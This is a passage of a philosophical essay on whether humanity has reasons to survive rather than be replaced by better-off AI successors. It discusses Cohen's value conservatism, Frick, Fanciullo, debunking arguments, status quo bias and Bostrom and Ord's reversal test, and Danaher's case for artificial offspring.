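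An obvious objection is that a better cathedral would have even finer stonework. A defender can reply that this stonework would be a reason to conserve the new cathedral once it stood, but that a reason to conserve something is different from a reason to build it. This distinction is fair, but there may also be good reasons to build the new cathedral, and the distinction alone doesn't tell us whether they outweigh the reasons to conserve the old one.

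To apply the proposal to humanity, a conservative would have to say which human features warrant conservation. Curiosity, humour and love are plausible candidates, and they would give even a visitor from another galaxy a reason to conserve humanity. Envy is much less plausible. Cohen wanted to keep some of our bad traits as part of the whole, but keeping the whole is harder to defend if the reason for conserving it comes from particular good features.

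### Attachment and contentment

Quigley develops a more psychological version of Scheffler's idea. People grow attached to things through familiarity, which can come from intensive work, such as months spent rebuilding a car engine, or from years of living in the same house. Breaking an attachment is painful, and we should count that pain when deciding what to do. Cohen kept a favourite pencil eraser that he didn't think especially valuable. Quigley thinks Cohen had the same sort of reason to keep it as someone has to keep a painting they have lived with for years.

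This account explains why we want lost things back and why the wish fades. After someone demolishes your childhood home, you are still intimately familiar with it, but over the years you grieve less and become attached to other places.

Quigley imagines a woman who has spent many years designing her dream home, down to the decor, but has never had it built. You could build it for her, or build a very different house that is slightly better and that she would eventually like slightly more. Quigley thinks it would be clearly better to build the one she designed. If he is right, the bias favours familiar things rather than existing things as such, though existing things are usually the most familiar.

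Quigley thinks conservatism needs a justification, and he finds it in Cohen's idea of accepting some things as given. Someone who is always looking for improvements will probably be less happy than someone who can be content, even if many of the improvements succeed. Much of the benefit comes from not making the comparisons at all, so it doesn't help to keep reminding yourself that contentment is good for you. Quigley suggests picturing a reasonable conservative as counting familiar things at 1.2 times their real value, and an unreasonable one as counting them at three times.

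A follower of Cohen might complain that this makes the reason too shallow, because it seems to concern our peace of mind and not the statue. If a pill could painlessly remove our attachment, the pain of losing the statue would no longer be a reason to keep it. Quigley can reply that a disposition to form attachments is part of a good life, so we shouldn't want such a pill. But he admits that, in principle, we might turn out to have good grounds for getting rid of our conservatism, although he doesn't expect this.

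Quigley also thinks his account is compatible with maximising value, because we can include the harm of broken attachments in the total. That makes it a weak objection to the handover. A successionist can set any grief the last human generation feels against the better lives of every later generation of successors, and over enough generations those lives will outweigh the grief.

Toby Handfield similarly argues that the most important reasons to prolong our species are partial ones, which come from the attachments and projects of the last few generations. He thinks impartial reasons will eventually favour hastening our end, so our descendants may face a tragic conflict between the two. If he is right about the partial reasons, they won't run out after a single generation, because whichever generation votes on the handover will have friends, traditions and unfinished work of its own.

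### Whether humanity is an existing thing

Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu raise a more basic problem for using Cohen's argument to keep humanity. Only particular human beings exist, not some abstract "humanity", and future humans don't exist yet. Unless we can make sense of humanity as an existing thing, the argument from particular value applies only to people who are alive now. The handover lets them all live out their lives, so a conservative would have nothing left to protect.

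Conservatism might even favour having fewer descendants. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu think Cohen's view appears to support extending existing lives rather than creating new generations. They describe a man called Edward, whose father died at 72 regretting all he hadn't done. Edward takes drugs that stop him ageing and give him another thirty years. A conservative who cared only about existing individuals should be pleased for Edward, and might not mind if nobody had children again.

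All Souls, Cohen's favourite example, is more than its present fellows, because the college can carry on after they have all left or died. Suppose they elect no new fellows, keep their rooms for life, and leave the buildings to a better research institute. Nobody loses a job, and there are no future fellows who could complain. But the college ends, and Cohen would surely say that the fellows had failed to preserve it. If humanity is like a college in this respect, the handover would fail to preserve humanity even though it harmed no individual.

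The comparison is imperfect because a college has statutes and a procedure for deciding who belongs to it, and humanity has neither. But humans share a line of descent, and each generation learns languages and customs from the one before. We can also think of a species as something that can last or end without it having statutes. People say that conservationists saved the California condor, and this makes sense even though future condors didn't exist at the time.

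The philosopher Johann Frick defends the idea that humanity itself is worth preserving. Fanciullo (2024), in *Why prevent human extinction?*, reports Frick's argument, which dates from 2017:

1. Humanity has final value, as do natural wonders, great works of art and cultures.
2. Responding properly to something with this kind of value involves being disposed to ensure that it survives.
3. So we have a moral reason to ensure that humanity survives.

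Frick accepts that other considerations can defeat this reason, for instance if future lives would not be worth living. He wants humanity to flourish, not merely survive. Because the reason comes from humanity's value, it doesn't depend on benefiting future people, which avoids the problem that they don't exist yet. But his second premise is vulnerable to Nebel's objection to Cohen. A pleasant sensation also has final value, and we have no reason to make it last. Frick's best reply is that humanity is much more like a culture than a sensation.

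It is less clear what Frick means by "humanity". Finneron-Burns (2024), in *'Humanity'*, discusses Frick's scenario in which humans continue to exist, but each generation starts from scratch, unaware that there was ever a previous one. Frick says that the species survives but much of what we mean by "humanity" is lost. Finneron-Burns observes that humanity begins to look like a corporate entity, separate from the human beings who make it up. We already think of colleges this way, though the idea sounds odd when applied to humanity. If each new set of fellows at All Souls had never heard of their predecessors, we might say that the college had ended even though people still occupied the building.

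If humanity is an existing thing, it could change and still be preserved, as All Souls can. Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu distinguish "organic" changes, which respect what a thing has been, from changes that break with its history. Installing electricity at All Souls was organic, but building a glass tower in the middle of the main quad would not be, even if it were done gradually. Human beings have changed too. The paper cites evidence that they have become less violent and better at intelligence tests, and few people would call that the end of humanity. A programme to ensure that all new babies are girls, an example the paper takes from the philosopher Robert Sparrow, is more doubtful. The paper suggests that a conservative could reject such a radical break even if it would make people better off. But Pugh, Kahane and Savulescu admit that they can't say exactly what makes a change organic,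 so a conservative can't always tell whether a particular change would preserve humanity.

### Fanciullo's objection

Fanciullo thinks we should be suspicious of any view on which humanity's survival has value beyond the welfare of the people who would live. He calls such views "additional value views". They include Frick's view and that of Patrick Kaczmarek and Simon Beard, who think the sacrifices past people made for the future will be worthwhile only if later generations exist and have lives worth living.

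His objection is that nobody can say in a principled way how much this additional value weighs. Suppose, for illustration, that ten billion more people will live if humanity continues. Each life is either barely worth living, which we can count as +1, or barely not worth living, which we can count as −1. Let *W* be the total welfare of these lives and *V* the additional value of humanity's survival. If we can simply add them, humanity's survival is better than extinction when:

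*W* + *V* > 0

If all the lives are barely worth living, everyone Fanciullo has in mind will prefer survival. If all of them are barely not worth living, he expects most to prefer extinction. So if we start with the good lives and make them bad one at a time, survival must at some point stop being better than extinction.

When the lives are evenly split, *W* is 0, and any positive *V* makes survival better. Turning one more good life into a bad one reduces *W* to −2. If survival is now no better than extinction, *V* can be at most 2, the difference between a life barely worth living and one that falls just short of that. This is a very small value for something that Frick compares to great works of art. If survival is still better, *V* must be greater than 2. With a *V* of 2,000, survival would stop being better once a thousand good lives had become bad, and with a *V* of 2 million, it would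 take a million. Fanciullo sees no principled reason to choose one of these numbers over another.

A defender might say that survival and extinction can be "imprecisely equal". It seems wrong to call either Einstein or Bach the greater genius. But they weren't exactly equal, because one more good paper wouldn't have made Einstein the greater genius. Perhaps humanity's value and the badness of unhappy lives are just as hard to compare. Fanciullo replies that the problem remains, because there must still be a point at which survival stops being imprecisely equal to extinction and becomes worse.

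He concedes that he hasn't shown additional value views to be false, because there may be a correct weight that we don't know. This seems important, since we often don't know exactly how much weight to give things that matter. For example, nobody can say how many headaches it would be worth suffering to save *David*, but few people conclude from this that the statue's beauty doesn't count.

His cases are also a problematic measure of humanity's value because they compare humanity's survival only with extinction, never with replacement by something else. Someone might hold that humanity has great value beyond the welfare of human lives, but only while their total welfare isn't negative. If the alternative were extinction, this extra value would affect which outcome is better only when total welfare was exactly zero, because any positive welfare already makes survival better. It could matter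 much more if the alternative were a successor. If human lives would contain 100 units of welfare and the successors' lives 120, an extra value of 50 would make keeping humanity better. This view has the odd consequence that a single life could remove all 50 units by tipping total welfare below zero. But it shows that comparing survival only with extinction could miss a value that might justify keeping humanity over a somewhat better successor.

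Fanciullo prefers the welfare aggregation view, on which only the number and quality of future lives matter. That view gives clear answers, but if it is true, humanity has no claim against successors whose lives contain more welfare.

### What each account would protect

Human practices and ways of valuing, such as burying the dead and grieving, are in some respects easier to protect than future people because they already exist. Nebel suggests, in defence of Scheffler, that we can be loyal to a type of experience without being loyal to each instance of it. If people lost the capacity for sexual pleasure but became better able to enjoy intellectual pleasure, we could regret the change even if they felt better overall. A conservative could say the same about grief or loyalty. No particular episode of grief needs to last, but we might have reason to hope that people remain able to grieve.

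The table applies each account to the handover. Most of these philosophers don't address all four columns, so many entries are inferences from their views.

| Account | Living people | Future humans | Human practices | Human ways of valuing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen: existing things with final value | Yes | Only if humanity is an existing thing | Yes, if they are valuable | Yes, as part of what human beings are like |
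| Scheffler: valuable things that we value | Yes, if we value them | Indirectly, through attachment to humanity | Yes, if we value them | Yes, if we value them |
| Nebel: what is good for the thing | Yes | Only if continuing is good for humanity itself | Only if a practice has a good of its own | Mainly for the sake of people who would be worse off without them |
| Sass: historical significance | Not as individuals | Only where a heritage needs living heirs | Yes, often strongly | Yes, where they belong to a heritage |
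| *Conservatism Reconsidered*: endings as losses | Yes | Only if humanity is an existing thing | Yes, if they are valuable | Yes, if they are valuable |
| *Warrants to conserve*: features that warrant conservation | Yes, if they have those features | Only if humanity has those features | Yes, if they have those features | Yes, though probably not envy |
| Quigley: attachment through familiarity | Yes | Rarely, because few people are familiar with them | Yes, while the attachment lasts | Yes, while the attachment lasts |
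| Frick: the final value of humanity | As members of humanity | Yes, if their lives would be good enough | Yes, where humanity would not survive without them | Yes, where humanity would not survive without them |

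## Whether the reasons survive an evolutionary explanation of human values

A successionist can accept that valuable things deserve some protection once they exist and still argue that natural selection gave people the belief that humanity is valuable. Or, without disputing humanity's value, she can attack the preference for keeping what we already have, which researchers also find in people's attitudes to mugs and electricity supplies. Both are debunking arguments, so she has to show that the belief or preference came from a source with no connection to the truth.

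### The "if" in Cohen's principle

Cohen's principle, as Nebel restates it, is conditional, so we need another premise before it tells us anything about humanity:

1. If an existing thing has final value, there is a reason to keep it.
2. Humanity exists and has final value.
3. So there is a reason to keep humanity.

Cohen's argument about the statue doesn't support the second premise, because he assumes that the statue is a fine one and asks what follows. A museum might have an excellent rule never to sell a genuine Vermeer, but if its curators learn that their expert identified Vermeers by tossing a coin, they no longer know whether the rule applies to the pictures the expert picked. A debunker thinks we are in the same position with humanity, because natural selection would have led people to think well of themselves whether or not they deserved it. If that undermines our belief that humanity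 is valuable, Cohen's principle can't restore it.

It is much less clear that a successionist can make this argument without undermining their own case. In the handover, the successors have somewhat better lives and values by a standard that the humans accept. Suppose that standard scores human lives at 100 and the successors' at 105. If we can trust it, human lives are worth a great deal. Otherwise, we have no grounds for thinking that the successors would be better. Humans arrived at the standard with evolved minds, so a general doubt about the values of evolved minds applies equally to both scores.

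The successionist might exempt one judgement from the doubt by arguing that anyone who has been happy knows directly that happiness is good, without having to trust an instinct. She also needs to claim that happiness counts equally in everyone. She can say that evolution explains this belief poorly, since selection is unlikely to have favoured creatures that cared as much about strangers' children as about their own, and that seems fair. But if happiness makes a life valuable, it makes many human lives valuable too, so the successionist has granted much of what Cohen's "if" requires.

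There are two ways around this. First, a standard might score human lives at −20 and the successors' at 5, so that the successors were better and humanity had nothing worth protecting. Some pessimists would accept that, though Shiller's argument doesn't need it. The second way is more troublesome for a conservative. A debunker can accept that individual lives are valuable and still question Frick's further claim that humanity as a whole has final value, because we can infer little about that from a standard for judging lives. And everyone now alive gets to live out their life in the handover anyway.

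### If humans had been different

People who oppose enhancement by appealing to human nature have often struggled to explain why features selected by a blind process should have special value. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* suggests that Cohen's view offers them an answer, since it would equally have supported preserving a very different human nature if we had had one.

This is a good answer to the complaint that human values are contingent, but it doesn't answer the complaint that their source is unreliable, and may even strengthen it. The alternative nature would have to be valuable too, but the lion-like humans that Street imagines would presumably judge themselves well worth keeping, infanticide included, and the ant-like humans would judge themselves the same way. A judgement that would be favourable whatever the facts were resembles the admiration of Kahane's doting mother,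 who would have praised her son for doing the opposite.

A conservative could reply that a species that judges itself valuable is nearly always right, because any species capable of asking the question would have curiosity, company and some joy. Similarly, someone who predicts every morning that it won't snow in Cairo is rarely wrong, even though they aren't responding to the weather. But we know about Cairo's climate from other evidence. To know that nearly every intelligent species is valuable, we would have to rely on our own judgements about the value of curiosity, company and joy, which the debunker also questions.

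### Oxford, Harvard and Belfast

Cohen worried about the origins of his own beliefs, though he was thinking of education, not evolution. In "Paradoxes of Conviction" (2000), he recalls that he studied philosophy at Oxford and could have gone to Harvard. Oxford philosophers of his generation mostly accepted a distinction between statements that are true by definition, such as "bachelors are unmarried", and statements that the facts make true, while those who went to Harvard mostly rejected it. Cohen accepted the distinction, but realised that he would probably have rejected it if he had gone to Harvard. This disturbed him, because having studied at Oxford is no evidence that the distinction is sound.

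Many people might have held different convictions if they had been born somewhere else. Cottingham, in *The Good Life and the “Radical Contingency of the Ethical”*, mentions a fervent Catholic in Belfast who might easily have been a Protestant if she had grown up a few streets away, and a modern European who finds human sacrifice abhorrent but might have thought it quite normal in ancient Mesopotamia or Peru. The Belfast case seems more unsettling. Few of us become less sure that human sacrifice is wrong when we remember that we might have been born in a society that practised it.

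The philosopher Roger White replied to Cohen in "You Just Believe That Because…" (2010). Roughly, he thinks that where a belief came from isn't in itself a reason to give it up. If Cohen should be troubled, it is because equally able people at Harvard considered the question and disagreed with him, which would be just as troubling if he knew nothing about how either side reached its view. This could also explain why the Belfast case seems worse, since the Catholic has intelligent Protestant neighbours she can talk to, whereas there are no living advocates of human sacrifice whom we regard as equally well informed.

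If White is right, evolution adds less to the debate about the handover than it first appears to. The lion-like humans are hypothetical, so no one actually holds their view. Shiller and Page do disagree with conservatives about humanity, and conservatives should take that seriously. But both sides share an evolutionary history, so that history can't explain why conservatives want humanity to continue while Shiller and Page are willing to see it replaced.

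However, Cohen's case differs from the evolutionary one in a way that helps the debunker. Cohen could examine the arguments his teachers at Oxford gave him, but natural selection gave our ancestors no arguments for the value of humanity. A realist who has only an evolved feeling to go on still has to explain why it is any guide to the truth, even if nobody disagrees with her.

### What attachment contains

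Debunking arguments can also challenge Scheffler's position, even though it begins with what people care about, and nobody denies that people care about humanity. Valuing something, in Scheffler's sense, includes believing that it is valuable, and Nebel's statement of the view covers only things *worth valuing*. A debunking argument can give reason to doubt that something is worth valuing, and if it succeeds, it may also lead people to value that thing less.

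Suppose the collector learns that the dealer who dated her Korean bowl gives the same date to everything he sells. The bowl may still be medieval, but she has lost her reason for thinking so. She will probably still feel a pang if it chips, but may be less sure that the feeling is justified. An evolutionary explanation could have the same effect on the people voting on the handover. They might still want humanity to survive but lose confidence that it deserves to. On Scheffler's account, they would then no longer fully value humanity.

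An evolutionary explanation of human values threatens the afterlife conjecture less, because people in an infertile world could lose confidence in their activities even if that confidence had never been justified. But Scheffler's further premise, that the activities really would be less valuable, is a judgement about value and is as open to the evolutionary challenge as any other.

Personal value seems to require fewer assumptions. The bride keeps her wedding dress because she got married in it, and no theory of how sentiment evolved could disprove that fact. Cohen's "they are us" also refers to a relation that plainly holds.

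But the bride also assumes that having worn the dress gives her some reason to keep it, and a debunker can ask where that assumption came from. In the case of humanity the question is awkward, because we would expect natural selection to produce concern for one's own kind. If value is independent of our attitudes, "they are us" may therefore be the most vulnerable of Cohen's reasons to debunking, even though the fact it appeals to is the hardest to deny.

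### Starting from what one already values

Street (2012), in *Coming to Terms with Contingency*, defends a mind-dependent view called Humean constructivism. As *Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* summarises it, whether something is a reason for a person to act depends on her normative point of view, which is roughly everything she already values. Schwartz and Velasco (2018), in *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism*, try to make this idea precise. In one example from this literature, a woman called Ann cares most about counting blades of grass. If she can't see the blades properly standing up, she has a reason to kneel.

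On the view that reasons start from what a person already values, explaining how Ann came to care about grass would not show that she had made a mistake, because there is no independent truth about grass that she was trying to discover. If she set aside everything she values and asked what there is reason to do, she would have no standard by which to answer.

Someone voting on the handover might love humanity, think it unfair to judge people by what they are made of, and want there to be as much happiness as possible. These values conflict. If her love of humanity survives being weighed against the others, it gives her a reason to vote no, and its evolutionary origin doesn't count against it. If it turns out to depend on a belief she rejects, such as the belief that machines can't suffer, it may not survive.

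An evolutionary explanation can still matter indirectly. If this voter doesn't want her deepest loyalties to be accidents of her ancestry, learning where her attachment came from might give her a reason to distrust it. But that reason would come from her own standards, and a voter who didn't share them could learn the same biology without changing her mind.

Street accepts that, on this defence, a perfectly consistent Caligula could have conclusive reason to torture people for fun if his values supported it. Kantian constructivists such as Christine Korsgaard try to avoid this result by arguing that anyone who reasons about what to do is already committed to basic moral principles, whatever else they value. Street denies that practical reasoning commits us to such principles. A conservative who adopts her view must therefore concede that a perfectly consistent successionist may have no reason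 to keep humanity.

*Constructivism, Intersubjectivity, Provability, and Triviality* points out that Street regards constructivism itself as true from every possible point of view, and argues that this is inconsistent with her constructivism about reasons for belief. Another objection is that working out what our values support requires judgement, which natural selection also shaped. These are real difficulties for Street's theory, but a conservative can use the more modest claim that if reasons start from what people already value, explaining the origin of those values isn't enough to take the reasons away. However, a conservative can't accept a mind-dependent view only because it would be convenient for humanity.

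### The preference for what we have

It is hard to see why natural selection would have favoured attachment to an institution like All Souls College, one of Cohen's examples. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* observes that his claims are a general account of value, developed independently and only later applied to human beings, and not an attempt to justify disgust at changes to human nature. Anyone who wants to debunk his principle therefore needs to explain why people favour existing things of all kinds. Psychology and economics offer status quo bias as an explanation.

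*The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord 2006) describes an experiment in which each student in one group received a decorated mug and each student in another received a large Swiss chocolate bar. All of them were then offered the chance to swap, and about 90 per cent kept what they had. Chance had decided who got which gift, so we would have expected about half of them to prefer the other one. This tendency to find a thing more desirable as soon as we own it is called the endowment effect, and Kahneman, Knetsch and Thaler (1991) discuss it along with other evidence of status quo bias.

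The students can't all have had special insight into the value of their own gift. Most of those who refused to give up a mug would have refused to give up the chocolate if the experimenters had handed them that instead. A debunker will say that Cohen's readers are like the students, in that they think the old statue should stay because it is there, and would have said the same about the new one if the sculptor had made it first.

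Bostrom and Ord accept that the students may quickly have grown fond of their mugs, which needn't be irrational. They find a study of Californian electricity customers harder to explain by attachment, since people are unlikely to grow fond of power cuts. Some of these customers had a much more reliable supply than others, and researchers asked each group to choose among six combinations of reliability and price. Among those with the more reliable supply, 60.2 per cent chose to keep it and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Among those with the less reliable supply, 58.3 per cent chose to keep it and only 5.8 per cent chose the more reliable one.

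Wording can produce a similar effect. In another experiment that Bostrom and Ord report, participants considered a disease that threatened to kill 600 people. In one group, 72 per cent chose a programme that would save 200 people for certain over a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When another group heard that 400 people would die under the same programme, only 22 per cent chose it. We can similarly describe the handover as the end of humanity or as the moment when happier people inherit the Earth. A voter whose answer depends on which description she hears has some reason to worry about that answer. She might reply that the cheerful description of the handover leaves out the loss, whereas both descriptions of the disease programme imply that 400 people will die.

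These experiments show that people often favour what they have, but none of them tested whether this tendency explains why people want to keep humanity. They also don't show that favouring an existing thing is always a mistake, so Bostrom and Ord propose a test for when it is.

### Applying the reversal test to humanity

Bostrom and Ord designed the reversal test for debates about human enhancement. Suppose someone thinks that it would be bad to raise human intelligence, even safely. Then:

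1. Ask whether it would also be bad to lower it.
2. If so, ask why the present level should be better than both a slightly higher one and a slightly lower one.
3. If there is no good answer, suspect status quo bias.

The test assumes that if a quantity could take a wide range of values, only a few of them will be better than their neighbours, so it would be a surprising coincidence if the actual value were one of them. The test doesn't prove bias, but it puts the burden of proof on the person who wants to leave things alone.

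To apply it to the handover, we need a quantity that could go up or down, and an obvious choice is how good the lives of the Earth's inheritors are. A conservative refuses somewhat better successors and would certainly refuse somewhat worse ones. She therefore seems to think that human lives are already exactly as good as the inheritors' lives should be, which would be a remarkable coincidence.

But she doesn't think that. She would be delighted if a cure for cancer made human lives better. She objects to a change in who lives the lives, which isn't a quantity that can be raised or lowered. We might instead measure the proportion of future people who are artificial. Nobody on Earth is artificial at present, so the proportion is zero and can't be lowered, which leaves no opposite change to consider. The test seems more useful for deciding whether people should be cleverer than whether they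 should exist.

Bostrom and Ord acknowledge in a footnote that the test gives a less definite verdict on very large changes, since a wide range of parameter values is more likely to contain a peak than a narrow one. This limit may apply to the successors, which would be only somewhat better than humans but could differ from them enormously in other ways. Clarke (2016) also argues that the test applies to fewer cases than Bostrom and Ord recognise, and that they overlook a way people can meet its burden of proof.

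Even where the test applies, a person can pass it by giving a good reason to stay put. Bostrom and Ord consider four:

- *Evolutionary adaptation.* Selection may already have found the best value, as it probably did for the ratio of heart size to body size.
- *Transition costs.* The change may be too expensive, as a switch to the metric system might be for the United States.
- *Risk.* The possible losses may outweigh the possible gains.
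- *Person-affecting ethics.* Perhaps we should benefit people who will exist anyway, and have no general moral reason to create new people with good lives.

Risk and cost give a conservative little help, because the handover excludes most of both. Evolutionary adaptation doesn't help either, because natural selection favoured reproduction, and Bostrom and Ord note that cruelty and cheating may have been adaptive. Janhonen's *Wisdom of the Established Pattern* (2023) defends status quo bias against them by suggesting that our innate inclinations probably have some lasting adaptive value. They may, but this is an odd defence against a debunker, who already believes our inclinations were adaptive and doubts that this makes them right. Person-affecting ethics is more promising. If we have no moral reason to create happy people, we have none to create happy successors, and Shiller's argument fails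 without any appeal to conservatism.

Bostrom and Ord also offer a "double reversal test". In their example, poison in the water supply is about to cause mild brain damage, and scientists have a therapy that raises intelligence just enough to offset it. People should surely take the therapy. Years later the poison starts to disappear, and everyone will become cleverer than before unless somebody adds more. Nobody would add more, so Bostrom and Ord conclude that raising intelligence would have been good even if there had never been any poison.

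We can adapt the frozen embryos case to the handover. If the successors already existed, many of us would not want them to die out to bring humanity back. This might suggest that we should agree to replace humanity with them in the first place. A conservative need not accept this, because her view protects whichever already exists, humanity or the successors. The double reversal test works only if all that matters is how the two outcomes compare in value, and Cohen denies that.

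### Nebel's defence of the bias

Bostrom and Ord define status quo bias as an irrational preference. Nebel (2015), in *Status Quo Bias, Rationality, and Conservatism about Value*, instead defines it as a disposition to prefer a state of affairs because it is the status quo. This definition leaves open whether the bias can be rational, and Nebel concludes that it sometimes is.

Nebel begins with subjective theories, on which people's reasons come ultimately from their own preferences. Many economists accept such a theory and also regard status quo bias as irrational, but he thinks they can't plausibly do both. They might say that people would lose the bias if they knew more, but economists have found it even where the chooser seems to have all the relevant information. Or they might say that it is arbitrary to favour something because it exists now. Nebel replies that preferring what exists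 *now* is no stranger than preferring what is good for *me*, which most economists think is perfectly rational.

The arbitrary origin of a value also doesn't settle whether we have reason to keep it. Nebel imagines a genie who offers to move British traffic to the right-hand side of the road, with every sign reversed and every driver remembering the new rule. Many people would say that Parliament has no reason to prefer the left, but this can't be because the original choice was arbitrary. If the first legislators had chosen the left out of superstition, that wouldn't change what Parliament should do today. It is the genetic fallacy to draw a conclusion about present reasons from the lack of a good motive in the past. Someone who dismisses attachment to humanity because evolution had no purpose in producing it makes much the same mistake.

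On objective theories, reasons come from features of the things we choose between. Here Nebel relies on Cohen's claim that there is reason to preserve existing valuable things. If Cohen is right, a person who opposes both raising and lowering human intelligence can pass the reversal test without claiming that its present level is ideal, since either change might damage something valuable, such as our ways of life. Nebel calls this a partial rescue, because the reason may not outweigh the benefits of greater intelligence.

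Nebel's defence is also conditional. It shows that *if* conservatism about value is true, some status quo bias is rational. A debunker can answer that people find conservatism plausible only because they have the bias. *Cohen's Conservatism and Human Enhancement* raises a similar suspicion. Nebel says he shares it but doesn't think it refutes conservatism, because whether the bias is an error is the question in dispute. Bostrom and Ord treat the mere existence of a thing as irrelevant and Cohen thinks it is relevant, so neither side can use its own assumption as evidence against the other.

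Nebel's example of Job may help resolve the deadlock. In the Bible, God allows Satan to kill Job's children and take his wealth, and afterwards gives Job ten more children and twice as many animals. Nebel thinks Job still has reason to regret the replacement, and surely he is right. It would be a mistake to dismiss Job's grief as mere loss aversion. So in at least one kind of case, preferring what exists is the right response, even though the same preference looks silly when applied to a free mug.

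Humanity seems more like Job's children than like driving on the left in one respect, because it contains things worth caring about for their own sake, while a traffic rule is only useful. But the comparison with Job isn't enough to justify rejecting the handover. His children died, whereas the last human generation lives out its natural life. The handover is closer to a childless couple leaving their house to a kind stranger, which does no one the kind of harm Satan did to Job.

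### An open preference for one's own kind

Nina Panickssery, a critic of successionism, concedes that it would be hard to justify a definition of value on which only biological humans counted. She objects to being replaced because she prefers her own kind, a preference she openly attributes to biology. She also prefers her own family to other people with similar traits, and would not have her relatives sterilised or killed to make room for people who were cleverer, kinder and happier. She accuses successionists of refusing to recognise that people have a preference for their own kind.

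It is difficult to debunk Panickssery's position by pointing out that her preference evolved, because she already says that it did and doesn't claim that humans are objectively more valuable.

But the preference can't be justified just by being innate. People plausibly also have an innate urge to hurt those who oppose them, which most of us try to suppress, and that urge would then be justified too. Panickssery can reply that the urge to hurt people conflicts with nearly everything else we care about, whereas preferring our own families mostly doesn't. This is a good reply, and very similar to Street's. But it means that the preference gives her a reason because she still endorses it after considering her other values, and it would give her the same reason if she had acquired it at school.

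The family comparison is weaker as an argument about the handover. Much of the horror in her example comes from the killing and sterilising, which the handover excludes. A closer comparison would be a family that freely decides to have no more children and leaves everything to the nicer family next door. Many people would still find that sad, and would think the family had some reason not to do it, but fewer would be horrified. Panickssery also accepts very gradual change if each generation endorses and gives rise to the next, so she seems to want to preserve a line of descent more than a fixed human nature.

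How much her preference can justify depends on the nature of value. If reasons start from what people already value, her preference can give her a reason directly. A realist will ask whether there is any independent reason to satisfy it. Shiller could agree that there is, and simply count her disappointment among the harms of the handover to people alive now.

### Which reasons remain

The table shows how each reason fares on the two views of value. An asterisk marks an inference that goes beyond what the writers claim.

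| Reason to keep humanity | If value is independent of our attitudes | If value depends on our attitudes |
|---|---|---|
| Cohen: particular value | Survives only if we can trust the judgement that humanity is valuable. A standard that favours the successors also supports the value of human lives, though perhaps not of the species* | Survives for people whose values, taken together, support it* |
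| Cohen: personal value ("they are us") | The relation is real, but the claim that it gives us a reason is highly exposed* | Survives if the attachment withstands reflection* |
| Scheffler: attachment to things worth valuing | Exposed, because valuing includes a belief about value* | Survives if the attachment withstands reflection* |
| Scheffler: activities that depend on a human future | The prediction about people's attitudes survives. The claim that the activities would be worth less is exposed* | Survives for people whose values make their activities depend on a human future* |
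| A general preference for what already exists | Sometimes rational if conservatism about value is true, according to Nebel | Subjective theories can't plausibly condemn it as irrational, according to Nebel |
| Panickssery: preference for one's own kind | Gives a reason only if there is independent reason to satisfy such preferences* | Survives for people who still endorse it after reflection* |

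## Whether AI successors could continue human values instead of replacing them

Even if some reasons to keep human values still hold after an evolutionary explanation, they may not be reasons to keep human beings. If AI successors could carry on those values, a conservative would have less reason to object to the handover. John Danaher's *Why we should create artificial offspring* goes further by using Scheffler's claim that our lives depend on a collective afterlife as a premise in an argument for building machines.

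### Danaher's argument

Danaher's model is Data, the android in *Star Trek: The Next Generation*, who builds himself a daughter called Lal. By "artificial offspring" Danaher means manufactured beings that perceive the world much as we do and care about similar things, but are less liable to illness and infirmity. They needn't be childlike or have parents. His argument runs:

1. The collective afterlife is an important source of meaning in our lives.
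2. We have reason to pursue projects that are more likely to support whatever gives our lives meaning.
3. So we have reason to pursue projects that make a collective afterlife more likely.
4. Artificial offspring are more likely than biological offspring to provide a collective afterlife of the kind that gives our lives meaning.
5. So we have reason to create artificial offspring.

The reason to create the offspring is what they would do for the meaning of our own lives, not how good their lives would be. Danaher also accepts that other obligations might outweigh this reason.

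In his first premise, Danaher broadens Scheffler's collective afterlife from human beings to "human-like beings" living in conditions roughly like ours. He defends the change with the infertility case, in which people despair even though they aren't mourning their own descendants in particular. Danaher concludes that genetic parenthood isn't what matters. He thinks it is enough if later generations have similar projects, values and traditions.

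This conclusion seems premature. The infertility case suggests that we care about strangers' children as well as our own, but all of those children would have been human, so we still don't know whether we would care about AI successors in the same way.

Danaher also offers a more direct test, in which the next generation will consist entirely of beings like Data, who share many of our hopes, and a meteor or a computer virus will wipe them out thirty days after you die. He thinks this would upset you about as much as Scheffler's asteroid. Perhaps it would, but someone whose house has burned down would also be distraught to lose the caravan they now live in, and that doesn't make the caravan as good as the house. A better test would ask people to choose between a future with human descendants and one with artificial ones.

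### Whether artificial offspring would do better

Danaher thinks artificial offspring might be better than humans at continuing our moral, scientific and artistic projects, because designers could make them tireless and less weak-willed. Artificial offspring might also last longer than humans. The Earth won't be habitable forever, and biological humans are badly suited to leaving it, since they need food, water and oxygen and don't live long enough to travel between stars. Danaher doubts Johnston's claim that Scheffler's view turns life into a Ponzi scheme, but thinks that, in case Johnston is right, it would be prudent to have successors who could continue the chain of generations for longer.

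Danaher adds that artificial offspring would avoid some of the moral problems of having children. Women would not have to bear most of the burden of producing them, and the offspring would not inherit painful disorders. The philosopher David Benatar argues that coming into existence is always a harm, partly because human lives contain so much cold, hunger and pain. Danaher doesn't endorse this view, but points out that designers could leave out much of what Benatar complains about.

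However, Danaher doesn't want the offspring to be too different from us. He thinks their abilities should be within the normal human range or slightly beyond it, because otherwise they might stop caring about our projects. This limit is hard to combine with the improvements he recommends. According to theories of embodied cognition, our bodies shape how we think and what we care about, and Scheffler himself argues that many of our values depend on our being vulnerable. Danaher replies that artificial offspring could still have accidents or lose power, and that the most important human projects, such as seeking knowledge, making art and relieving suffering, don't require a body that gets ill. That is plausible for mathematics, but it would be odd to entrust the relief of suffering to beings who may never have felt pain.

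Danaher also considers an objection that Shiller faced, that we could improve human beings instead. Like Shiller, he would rather start from scratch, and he adds that humans enhanced enough to escape these frailties would be another kind of artificial offspring. He says only that we should proceed with care when it comes to the danger that clever machines might pose to humanity. He observes that we already have a biological route to a collective afterlife and can build the artificial one gradually.

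Danaher's argument supports having both humans and artificial offspring more strongly than it supports the handover. Suppose each has a one in ten chance of dying out over the next few thousand years, and that these risks are independent. The chance that the collective afterlife will end is then 10 per cent with only one of them and 1 per cent with both. Someone who accepted Danaher's whole argument would therefore have a reason to create successors and a reason to vote against the handover, unless the successors endangered humanity.

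### Keeping what we value and keeping valuing

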